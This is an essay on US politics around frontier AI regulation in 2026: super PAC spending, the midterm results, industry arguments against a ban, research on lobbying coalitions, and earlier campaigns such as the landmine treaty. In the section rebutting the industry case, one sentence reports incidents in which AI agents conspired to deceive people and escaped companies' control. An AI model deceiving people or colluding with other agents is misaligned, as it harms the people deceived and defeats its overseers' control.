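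Leading the Future may not have needed to win to achieve its main aim. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White pointed out that one junior member of Congress would have had little effect on AI law, and argued that super PACs mainly want to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg much the same about both networks. A state legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill now knows that it could attract millions of dollars in attack adverts, and perhaps millions in support.

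The spending hasn't deterred everyone. On the same day in Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after refusing to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure and making AI super PAC money a campaign issue. Bores said the New York result showed that AI had moved to the forefront of politics, and he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in September. But these examples can't show how many lawmakers the spending deterred, because those who quietly decide not to sponsor a bill don't make the news.

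### AI companies as allies

In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." The remark was awkward for the safety side because Lasher was treating Public First, which had presented itself as a defender of the public against the AI industry, as part of that industry.

This is partly fair. Anthropic is a business that builds frontier AI, so it falls outside civil society. It may sincerely want stronger rules, but it could also profit from rules it already meets and a new competitor would find expensive. Opponents can therefore describe a dispute about public safety as one between two companies, as much of the press did when covering the Manhattan race.

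Sledge reports that Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit millions on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. This condition achieves less than it seems to, because a group with one donor who funds only research and education can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

Company money may also affect what a group asks for. A network that relies on Anthropic's money could easily push for safety testing, but it would find it much harder to campaign for the Sanders–Casar ban, which might end its donor's main business.

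*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that describes itself as a group of workers and activists. They were opposing a political network that OpenAI's president had helped to fund, and they may have risked their careers by doing so. Their donations are therefore more convincing evidence of worry than a corporate donation would be, though they don't show that the public supports a limit.

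Sharing some aims with Anthropic does not make the unions and churches that signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration industry fronts. They would still be wise to keep a clear distance from Public First, because voters who see an advert about AI safety usually won't look up who paid for it.

### Guardrails Action's letter

On 7 October, four weeks before the midterm elections, the group Guardrails Action warned politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to AI safety regulations, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

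Guardrails Alliance, which appears to be its sister organisation, announced $1.2 million of adverts the same day. The adverts attacked three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported: the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and the Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez in California. Including Gomez was a good decision, because a group that attacks only Republicans gives Democrats no reason to fear it and lets Republicans dismiss it as part of the other party. But Gomez's opponent was a democratic socialist, so the choice doesn't show that the group would ever help a Republican.

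The timing limited what the letter could achieve. By October, candidates have settled on their messages, and some voters have already voted. A threat like this works better a year earlier, when a politician can still change position and a challenger can still enter the race. The threat may therefore matter more in 2028, if politicians believe the group can deliver what it promised.

### The November midterms

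Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, but became much more cautious after New York. Shortly before election day, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

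White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, went through the competitive races one by one. These are the ones in which AI groups spent more than $250,000:

| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million or more for Darline Graham (Republican), mainly from Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Rogers lost |
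| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) from the same group | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in the primary from a group focused on AI regulation | Evans lost to Rutinel |
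| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

South Carolina was the industry's most embarrassing defeat. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and accused Graham of caring more about the president's data centre than about the cost of living. Colorado was the safety groups' best result, because they had helped Rutinel in the primary and then opposed the incumbent. All three candidates whom Guardrails Alliance attacked in October were in races still too close to call the morning after the election.

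Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) came close to concluding that voters punished politicians for taking AI money. But the finding means little without knowing how many of the House Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If the share was also about 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans.

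Republicans did badly almost everywhere, so any group that had backed mostly Republicans in close races would have done badly too. Public First wanted stronger rules, and its candidate in Alabama still lost. Rich donors with other interests also did badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Elon Musk's pick lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. A better test would compare Republicans who took AI money with Republicans in similar districts who did not.

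Data centres probably hurt some candidates. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on adverts against data centres, according to Newsweek, much more than all the AI super PACs spent in total. Campaigns don't usually spend that much on a subject unless their own polling shows that it works. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told the magazine that the election was about "costs and corruption", and that voters resented paying higher electricity bills while builders got tax breaks.

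David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, disagrees. In a commentary listed on Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* page, he argues that voters want a pause on AI itself. The polls give this some support, but the election results don't. Members of Congress who won by attacking data centres can keep their promises to voters by passing a law on electricity bills, without limiting AI itself.

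Some candidates made promises about AI itself. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, told a rally in September that a capable president would send inspectors into frontier laboratories and "lead the world toward an AI treaty" (Colvin 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). Ossoff won in a state that Trump had carried two years earlier. Forecasters already considered the seat likely to stay Democratic, so the promise may not have won him any votes, but it evidently didn't lose him enough to change the result.

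The industry hasn't lost its access to Congress. AI companies and their executives also give directly to candidates. Citation Needed's *Elections* page lists $108,887 for Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and $104,300 for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Both were in safe seats, so the donors presumably cared more about goodwill than about affecting the result. They even gave Ossoff $112,750.

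The industry may have lost some of its power to frighten lawmakers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, admitted in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Lawmakers who feared becoming the next Bores have less reason to worry than they did in June. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and its main donors could easily replace what it spent.

### The case against limits

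Companies and their allies also make arguments, some of them strong. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, set out several in reply to the Sanders–Casar bill. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, called a ban "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, make workers more productive and lower costs for families. He said these benefits are "already tangible", whereas many of the worst risks "remain speculative".

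Campaigners often reply that they would ban only superintelligence and keep specialised AI. ControlAI's British statement, for instance, praises systems that advance science and medicine. This answers part of the objection, since a program that predicts protein shapes would remain legal under almost any ban. But companies increasingly use the same general-purpose models for research, office work and programming, and a ban on systems that match humans across a broad range of tasks could stop the next version of those models. Campaigners should admit that some patients might then wait longer for a treatment.

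Whether the delay is worth it depends on the size of the risk. If more capable AI would save a million lives a year, a ban that postponed it by ten years would lead to 10 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so the ban would save more lives than were lost to the delay if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 800. Many people who worry about AI think the risk is far higher than that.

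The calculation depends on the ban reducing the risk, and Castro doesn't think it would. ITIF argues that China would keep developing AI, so the United States would give up economic and military advantages "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". If that is right, the 10 million lives would be lost without reducing the risk. Supporters of a ban propose an international agreement in response, and the case for a ban is much weaker without one.

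ITIF's description of the risks as speculative has held up less well. In 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Musk, called for more government oversight after a series of hacks in which AI agents conspired to deceive people. The incidents show that companies can lose control of today's agents, which until recently was also a prediction. Nobody died in them, and they don't prove that a more capable system would escape control permanently.

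Castro would deal with the danger by continuing safety research, testing and security work while companies build more capable systems. This plan is reasonable if safety work keeps up, but it doesn't require anyone to stop if safety work falls behind. A law could add that requirement by making a company pass a test before training its next model, which would be a binding limit but wouldn't prohibit progress. ITIF's statement was about a total ban, and its argument about lost benefits is much weaker against such a rule.

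Trump made a local version of the competitiveness argument in August, when he warned that communities that refused data centres would end up "backwards and poor". A town can lose investment by turning a developer away, but Huynh's complaint about tax breaks and electricity bills suggests why many towns were willing to take that risk.

Leading the Future argues more narrowly, with its co-leader Josh Vlasto saying that it wants a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails" and that Congress should act soon because people are adopting AI so quickly. Companies that operate in every state have a fair complaint if they must follow dozens of conflicting rules. But the network wants light national rules that override stricter state laws, and it spent $8 million trying to keep the co-author of one such law out of Congress.

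## What research on lobbying coalitions has found

Coalitions that combine different kinds of organisation tend to get what they want more often than coalitions of similar organisations, at least on issues that attract a lot of lobbying. The measured advantage is usually modest, and nobody has shown that diversity causes it. Hardly any of the research concerns laws that would stop large companies from building their next product.

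### Money and the status quo

The AI industry's poor results in the 2026 elections fit a broader pattern in lobbying, in which the side that contributes more to campaigns is no more likely to win. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, examined a random sample of 98 issues on which people lobbied the US federal government between 1999 and 2002, weighted toward issues with more lobbying. The side with larger campaign contributions won 50% of the time, according to Mahoney and Baumgartner's *Partners in Advocacy* (2015).

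One reason is that rich and poor groups often want the same thing. Opponents of a proposed bill of rights for patients reported $41 million in lobbying expenses and supporters reported $20 million, but the biggest spender, the American Medical Association, was a supporter. Money may also matter before the lobbying starts. The sample contained only issues that somebody was lobbying on, so it would miss any that wealthy interests had kept off the agenda. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that inequality between groups shows up mainly at that earlier stage.

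On roughly 60% of the issues, policy hadn't changed at all after about four years. Political scientists call this status quo bias. Opponents can block a change at any stage, and most officials are busy with other issues. When policy did change, the change was often large, so years without progress aren't good evidence that a campaign will never succeed.

Status quo bias makes a federal limit on frontier AI harder to pass, but it also makes pre-emption harder, because a company that wants Congress to override state AI laws is asking for a change, and campaigners have the easier job of blocking it. An important difference from most lobbying is that companies keep building more capable systems if Congress does nothing about frontier AI, whereas hospitals carry on much as before if it does nothing about a Medicare payment schedule.

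### Allies inside government

Support from officials predicted success much better than money did. The side with more high-level officials won 78% of the time. Mahoney and Baumgartner therefore used the same data, which covered 2,221 advocates on 214 sides, to study why some sides attract more officials. They counted only officials who took a leading role, not those who merely signed a letter.

An individual group's budget and campaign contributions made no clear difference to how many officials joined its side, but the side's combined resources did. An increase of one standard deviation in those resources was associated with 46% more officials. Sides that included the White House had 77% more, and sides that included a party's congressional leaders had 85% to 96% more. Officials seem to join when they think a side can win, and a president's support is a strong sign that it can.

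Mahoney and Baumgartner didn't record who joined first, so some groups may have followed the officials. They concluded from their interviews that groups usually sought out officials rather than the reverse. This is reasonable evidence about a typical case, but we can't tell from it how much of the 78% to credit to the groups.

In 2000, a very diverse coalition failed to stop Congress from granting China permanent normal trade relations, which President Clinton wanted. The coalition included Friends of the Earth, the Veterans of Foreign Wars, the AFL-CIO and campaigners for Tibet. Business groups supported Clinton, and both sides lobbied members of Congress in much the same way, dividing up lists of names at weekly meetings. But a congressional leader on the losing side complained that the White House could also help members with other things they wanted, such as a road project. Campaigners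 for a limit on AI have the same disadvantage while Trump opposes one.

### Getting a bill through committee

Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, studied the stage at which most bills in Congress die, using data on 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 and the public positions organisations took on them. Lorenz sorted the organisations into 430 industries and causes and counted how many of these interests were represented on each side of a bill. Three drug companies would count as one interest, while a doctors' association, a health insurer and a patients' group would count as three. A bill's net diversity was the number of interests supporting it minus the number opposing it.

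A bill was more likely to get a committee's attention when its supporters were more diverse than its opponents. An increase in this difference from one standard deviation below the average to one above, about 18 interests, raised the chance by 9.3 percentage points. A similar increase in the net number of supporting organisations, about 43, lowered it by 10.8 points. Campaign contributions had no clear effect.

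Lorenz's figures can also be used to estimate the effect of adding one supporter to a bill that already has more supporters than opponents. The odds of committee action rise by about 2% if the supporter represents a new industry or cause, but fall by about 1% if that industry or cause is already represented among the bill's supporters. An AI campaign with ten safety groups would therefore gain more from adding a nurses' association than an eleventh safety group, although neither would make much difference.

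Lorenz's explanation is that committee chairs have little time and don't want to waste it on bills that will fail later. A member of Congress may ignore an insurer but listen to a farmers' group from home, so a bill with many kinds of supporters has a better chance of appealing to enough members. Chairs can use the diversity of a bill's supporters to judge quickly whether it is worth considering.

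A bill's sponsor matters far more than the number of interests supporting it. In Lorenz's main model, a bill from a majority-party member of the committee had about 12 times the odds of one from a minority-party member outside it. Adding 18 interests multiplied the odds by only 1.8. If a campaign had to choose, it would probably do better to find one well-placed sponsor than to spend a year collecting endorsements.

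Diversity helped more when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, according to LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz's account of the research for general readers. When one party controlled both, however, diversity went with a lower chance of committee action on minority-party bills. Lorenz found this puzzling. The result probably rests on few successful bills, since committees rarely take up the minority's proposals.

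Sanders and Casar announced their bill under those unfavourable conditions. From January 2027 Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president, the arrangement under which diverse coalitions did best. But Lorenz measured only committee action, and Trump could still veto a bill that Congress passed.

The data are also a selective sample, because MapLight, which collected them, chose bills that had made the news or moved forward. Committees approved about 21% of the bills in its records but only 7% of all bills. Lorenz argues that such selection would normally make effects look smaller than they are, but the results are still weak evidence about bills that nobody noticed.

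### Prominent and obscure issues

In Europe, whether diversity helps a coalition seems to depend on how much lobbying an issue attracts. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, examined 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Britain, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Diverse coalitions were more likely to get the policy they wanted when many advocates were active on an issue, while coalitions of similar groups did better when few were.

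Junk thinks policymakers worry more about a backlash when an issue is prominent, so they value signs of broad support. Members of a mixed coalition also have more reason to settle their differences when they face a lot of competition. On an obscure issue, they still have to negotiate with unfamiliar partners and risk annoying their own supporters, but gain little from it.

The sample is fairly small, with only about 2.4 coalitions per issue. Their outcomes also weren't independent, because when two coalitions want opposite things, one can win only if the other loses. But the reversal makes sense, and this is the only one of the main studies that includes Britain.

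Frontier AI is now clearly a prominent issue by Junk's measure, which is based on the number of advocates rather than the number of voters who care. That prominence favours a coalition of unions, churches and scientists when it asks for a limit in general terms. But a dispute about how to count the computation used in a training run may attract only a dozen specialists, and a few technical organisations that agree might handle it better than the full coalition.

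### Influence on federal agencies

American agencies write the detailed rules that put laws into effect. An agency usually publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, and issues a final rule. It doesn't have to accept the comments, but it must respond to them, and a group that thinks the agency ignored its evidence can sue. Researchers like to study this process because the comments are public and groups that work together often sign the same one.

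According to Dodyk's review of the field, the first studies found either no link between coalitions and lobbying success or a negative one. Nelson and Yackee (2012) later found that coalitions influenced agency rules when their members presented a consensus and could supply technical information. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations reviewed by the White House budget office and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the text. They had expected lobbying to work best when different groups agreed, but business groups lobbying alone were also associated with changes, while public interest groups lobbying alone were not.

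The most relevant study for AI campaigners is Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021). It covers nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Dwidar used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that appeared in both a coalition's comment and the final rule. The more phrases the two shared, the more influence Dwidar credited to the coalition.

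This method could mistake a quotation for influence when a comment quotes the draft rule and the final rule keeps that passage. Dwidar removed such quotations by hand from about 225 comments and got nearly the same scores, with a correlation of about 0.92. A harder problem is that the software counts words without measuring their importance. An agency could copy three paragraphs about record-keeping from a comment and reject the comment's one request that would have cost companies money.

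Organisationally diverse coalitions had significantly more influence, but bipartisan coalitions did not. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Dwidar gave Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as an example of organisational diversity. The ACLU working with the National Rifle Association would be bipartisan. Coalitions also had more influence on rules that attracted little attention. This doesn't contradict Junk, because it concerns coalitions in general rather than the added value of diversity.

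Dwidar thinks that different kinds of organisation bring different knowledge, so their joint comments are better. There may be other reasons, such as powerful members. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, a later study of groups representing women, people of color, Native nations and the poor, found that organisational diversity and money made a difference, but working in a coalition did not by itself. Dwidar's dissertation, *Power to the partner*, found that advocates for minorities gained influence when their coalitions included more elite partners. If powerful members are the reason, a respected medical association might help an AI coalition because officials already listen to it, rather than because it makes the coalition more varied.

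### What this means for pairing left and right

Dwidar's result is a warning to campaigners who work hard to match each progressive with a conservative. A left-wing campaign group and a right-wing one may have the same skills, such as mobilising voters and writing press releases. An agency drafting a licence for AI developers would learn more from an insurer, a hospital and a union of software workers, even if all three had the same political leaning.

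However, the evidence that bipartisanship doesn't help is weaker than the evidence that organisational diversity does. Most of the coalitions Dwidar studied consisted of nonpartisan groups, sometimes with groups leaning towards one party. If few contained both Democratic and Republican groups, the study could have missed a real benefit. Heaney and Leifeld also argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they take its bipartisanship as a sign that it will succeed.

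Legislators also have different needs from the officials who write rules. Unlike an agency official, a Republican senator faces voters and might need political cover from a conservative organisation. Lorenz didn't measure partisan diversity, so there is no comparable test for Congress, and Dwidar's study doesn't show that Republican endorsements are useless there.

Agencies also work within laws that Congress has already passed, so even good technical advice wouldn't let an agency prohibit superintelligence unless Congress had given it that power. The research on rulemaking will become more useful to campaigners if they win a law that leaves a regulator to set the thresholds and tests. They would then need members who can write a detailed comment, which Dwidar says can be as much work as lobbying Congress.

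Campaigners can have both kinds of diversity in one coalition. The two were almost unrelated in Dwidar's data, with a correlation of about 0.1. A union and an evangelical church together provide both, while two think tanks from opposite parties provide only one.

### Evidence from California

The largest body of evidence comes from California, where committee staff write an analysis of each bill and list the organisations that have sent letters for or against it. Nhat-Dang Do, in *Achieving Representation Through Racial Minority Interest Groups (RMIG) in the United States* (2022), used these records to study groups that represent racial minorities. In 2026 Do published results from more than 250,000 analyses, covering 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018.

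Do calculates a coalition's diversity score from the share of its members that belong to each type, such as business, labour or government. Do squares the shares, adds them up and subtracts the total from one. A coalition of ten unions scores 0. One with four unions, four churches and two companies scores 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04), or 0.64.

Bills with larger or more diverse coalitions behind them were more likely to pass the two chambers. A full point of diversity raised the odds by 20% to 25%, and each additional supporter raised them by 1% to 3%. These effects are small. If a bill supported only by ten unions had a 50% chance of passing, replacing six of them with the churches and companies above would raise that chance to about 53%. Diversity also helped large coalitions less than small ones.

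Minority groups were in larger and more diverse coalitions than other groups, but they gained less from that size and diversity. This disadvantage largely disappeared in the quarter of coalitions whose members had most often taken the same side before. In those coalitions, diversity was associated with success, but size was not. Legislators may trust partners who have worked together for years, or the members may have learned to negotiate with each other. Groups with a long shared record in California may also be mostly those that agree with its Democratic majority and would have won anyway.

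Two police reform bills from 2019 and 2020 illustrate the argument. Shirley Weber's bill, which passed, had more than 200 supporting organisations of eight types, while Steven Bradford's, which failed, had 66 of six types. Do points out that a civil rights group backing both bills had previously sided 27 times with a union in Weber's coalition, but only 13 times with one in Bradford's. This is fairly weak evidence. Weber also amended her bill, after which the main police organisations dropped their opposition, and that probably mattered more than which groups had worked together before.

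The unions, churches and safety groups that now work together on AI have hardly any history of doing so. Do's evidence suggests they might benefit from cooperating on a few smaller bills before attempting a ban. State legislatures are a natural place to start because many more bills pass there. In California, about two-thirds of the bills that minority groups supported passed both chambers, roughly the same share as for business groups.

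### Why the correlations may mislead

Groups choose which bills to support, and they have good reasons to prefer ones that will pass. Suppose a legislature considers 100 bills. Half are popular and have a 60% chance of passing, and half are unpopular and have a 10% chance. Diverse coalitions form behind 40 of the popular bills and 10 of the unpopular ones but have no effect on whether they pass. On average, 25 of their 50 bills will pass, compared with 10 of the other 50. A researcher who couldn't see which bills were popular would wrongly conclude that diverse coalitions raised the success rate from 20% to 50%.

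Researchers try to correct for this by comparing bills on similar topics, with similar sponsors, in the same years, but they can't measure everything lobbyists know. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure on federal agencies, raises the same possibility about mass campaigns, which organisers may launch mainly when they expect to win.

The studies could also understate what diversity achieves, because groups sometimes look for unusual partners when a bill is in trouble. According to Do, larger and more diverse coalitions may form around difficult or controversial bills. Since errors in both directions are possible, it is hard to say whether the published estimates are too high or too low.

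Success can also attract supporters. Once a committee schedules a bill, organisations that had ignored it may take a position. Lorenz accounts for the total number of groups on each bill and argues that latecomers wouldn't consistently come from new industries and join the supporting side. This is plausible, but an industry that sees a bill advancing could well endorse it in return for an exemption.

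The studies also measure quite different things:

| Study | What counted as a coalition | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Mahoney and Baumgartner | Everyone who wanted the same outcome, even if they never spoke | Officials took a leading role on that side |
| Lorenz | All organisations publicly on one side of a bill | A committee took up the bill |
| Junk | Groups actively working together | Policy matched what the coalition wanted |
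| Dwidar | Groups that signed the same comment | The final rule shared the comment's wording |
| Do | All organisations that sent letters on one side | Both chambers passed the bill |

Lorenz and Do would count an AI company and a church as allies if both happened to support the same bill. Their results therefore show how bills fare when many kinds of organisation support them, but not what happens when an organiser brings those organisations together, which is what FLI and other conveners are paying for.

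Junk measures success by preference attainment, or whether the outcome matched what the group wanted. A group can attain its preference by luck or because the government already agreed with it. It can also raise its score by asking for less. A coalition that asked the White House to publish a voluntary framework and got it would score higher than one that demanded a ban on superintelligence and got a licensing law, although the licensing law would do far more to limit AI.

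Experiments would help, but there are few. In *Teaming up with strangers*, Junk and Aizenberg describe previous work on why groups join coalitions as a series of correlational studies, and propose a survey experiment on how groups choose their partners. A campaign could run its own useful test by randomly assigning legislators to receive the same letter from either ten similar organisations or ten organisations of different kinds.

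### Which findings apply to AI

Status quo bias almost certainly applies, because it comes from how legislatures work, not from what a bill is about. Allies in government probably matter too.

A diverse coalition would probably help campaigners for AI limits too, though these studies are not a reliable guide to how much. Three of them found a benefit from organisational diversity in different settings, and Junk's suggests that it should help on a prominent issue such as AI. The evidence on numbers is much less consistent. Having more supporters was associated with success in California and in the rules Dwidar studied, but with failure in the committees Lorenz studied. Campaigners therefore have little reason to keep collecting endorsements from organisations that resemble their existing supporters.

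No one has tested these findings on a proposal like the Sanders–Casar bill. Most lobbying concerns matters such as payment rates, tax breaks and exemptions, where the losing side can usually accept a compromise and stay in business. A company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on training more capable models can't easily compromise on a law against training them. It has reason to spend far more on fighting the law than the firms in these studies did, and at that level of spending, the link between money and success may no longer be weak.

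The companies can recruit diverse allies of their own. Hospitals may want better diagnostic tools, construction unions may want to build data centres, and small businesses may depend on AI for their accounts. Lorenz's measure subtracts the diversity of a bill's opponents from that of its supporters, so by that measure, persuading a hospital association to stay neutral would help the bill as much as recruiting a new kind of supporter. Keeping the association neutral might require an exemption for medical systems, which some of the bill's strictest supporters would dislike.

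## Earlier campaigns for binding limits on technologies and hazards

Some past campaigns tried, with mixed results, to stop powerful companies or armies from using technologies they wanted. Campaigners won a climate law in Britain, a treaty against landmines, and a halt to new genetically modified crops in Europe. The American movement for a nuclear freeze drew far bigger crowds than any of these but never won a binding law.

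### The Big Ask

By 2004 Britain was likely to miss its target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2010. Bryony Worthington, a campaigner at the environmental group Friends of the Earth, thought a single-year target was a mistake anyway, because a government could hit it and then let emissions rise again. Her colleague Martyn Williams drafted a two-page bill that would require cuts every year, with annual reports to Parliament and financial penalties for ministers who repeatedly failed. The campaign for the bill, which became the Big Ask, sought cuts of at least 3% a year.

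*Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Carter and Childs, is the fullest account of the campaign. Childs helped to run the campaign and so had a reason to think well of it, but ministers and officials from the time also say it mattered. The campaigners chose not to specify how the government should cut emissions. They didn't even rule out nuclear power, because an argument about it could have lost them supporters.

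When Friends of the Earth first asked other environmental groups to support the Big Ask, WWF and the bird charity RSPB preferred to wait, and Greenpeace rejected the idea. Friends of the Earth went ahead alone and closed many of its other campaigns to free up staff. It also helped to form Stop Climate Chaos, a coalition of environmental, development and faith groups and trade unions that more than 100 organisations eventually joined. The coalition came fairly late, so it does not explain the campaign's result by itself. Its members were also split over whether to back the Big Ask.

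Most of the pressure came from constituents. About 200 postcards seemed enough to persuade an MP to sign a parliamentary motion for the law, so local groups spread their work across constituencies. By late 2006, constituents had personally lobbied 620 of the 646 MPs, and 412 had signed. By the time the law passed, more than 200,000 people had contacted their MP, according to Friends of the Earth Europe's *World's first climate law is a victory for people power* (2008). ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026, according to lgonza. At 200 per MP, that would be enough to persuade about 50 MPs if an email counted for as much as a postcard.

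The government still resisted. Ministers thought a law was unnecessary, and Gordon Brown, who then ran the Treasury, had been through a hard fight with business over an earlier energy levy. But this time business was divided, and some energy companies joined environmental groups in asking for annual targets because they wanted certainty before investing.

The turning point came when the parties began competing over climate change. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and took up the issue to soften his party's image. On 1 September 2006 he called for a climate bill alongside the director of Friends of the Earth, and the Liberal Democrats backed one the same day. David Miliband, the environment secretary, said privately that Labour couldn't be the only party against the idea. Within six weeks he had announced a bill.

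MPs approved the Climate Change Act in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) gives 465 to 5, probably because it includes the two MPs on each side who counted the votes. Campaigners had persuaded ministers to raise the target for 2050 from a 60% cut to 80%. They had also wanted annual targets, which Miliband called "silly" because one cold winter could cause a missed target, but the Act sets five-year carbon budgets instead. Worthington, whom Miliband had hired to help draft the bill, had come to think the fight over annual targets was a distraction.

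The Act binds the government, not companies, and doesn't specify which policies to use. That made it easier to support, since it didn't immediately raise anyone's costs. A similar AI law might require ministers to keep the risk from AI below some level and let them choose how. MPs would probably accept it more readily than a ban, but it wouldn't bind developers until ministers made further rules.

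The Act has held up fairly well. A Conservative government raised the target to net zero in 2019, and the High Court has twice ruled that a government's plan for meeting a carbon budget was unlawful. Carbon Brief counts 69 countries with similar framework laws, up from four in 2008. But the consensus between the parties has not lasted. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act. *'A decisive moment'* (Holder, 2026) reports that MPs comfortably approved the next carbon budget in June 2026, over Conservative and Reform UK opposition. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a Conservative MP's motion for repeal that September.

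### Landmines

Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They wanted a total ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. By 1999 the campaign had over 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries.

Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, credits the campaign's loose structure for its success. The campaign had no central office, so members couldn't leave the work to headquarters. Many were aid agencies, medical charities and human rights groups that dealt with mines in the countries where they worked, and governments came to rely on them for information. The churches and unions that have signed statements on superintelligence don't have comparable first-hand knowledge of it.

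The campaign got its opening on 3 May 1996, when governments finished reviewing an existing weapons convention without agreeing to ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to meet in Ottawa. Fifty states took part that October, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *International Strategy Conference*. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to negotiate a treaty within a year. Campaigners gave him a standing ovation, but many diplomats doubted that the move was wise, according to *The Ottawa Process*, a review of lessons for campaigners. Williams recalled that even governments that sincerely wanted a ban were "horrified".

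Austria drafted the treaty, and governments negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997. They didn't require consensus, so no single country could block it, and they refused to weaken it to suit the United States. That December, 121 governments signed by Williams's count, or 122 according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. The treaty took effect in March 1999.

The main opponents were large military powers, and China, Russia and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). The treaty may still have influenced some countries that did not join. For more than two decades, the United States produced no new antipersonnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

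That restraint has weakened badly. The United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and in December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy allowing wider use of them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, and the mine-clearance charity MAG expected Finland and Poland to follow within two months. All five border Russia. Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty, but the other members said the text doesn't allow this.

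Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. About 84% were civilians, according to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty, so the total is a poor measure of whether members complied with it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) nevertheless attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

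The departures are a warning for anyone who wants a treaty on superintelligence. These countries kept a ban for 12 to 22 years while a hostile neighbour stayed outside it, then left when they felt threatened. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that they left mostly to show determination, and that mines may hurt their own citizens more than an invader. If so, governments will abandon a limit even on a weapon of doubtful value, and would presumably be quicker to abandon one on a technology they thought could decide a war.

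### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was short and left existing arsenals in place. Doctors, churches, unions and town meetings took it up, and in 1983 the Catholic bishops called for a similar halt.

The movement grew quickly because people were frightened. The Senate had shelved an arms treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Reagan was expanding the American arsenal, and some officials talked about surviving a nuclear war. In June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York. That autumn voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that voted on them, and national support was around 70% in polls.

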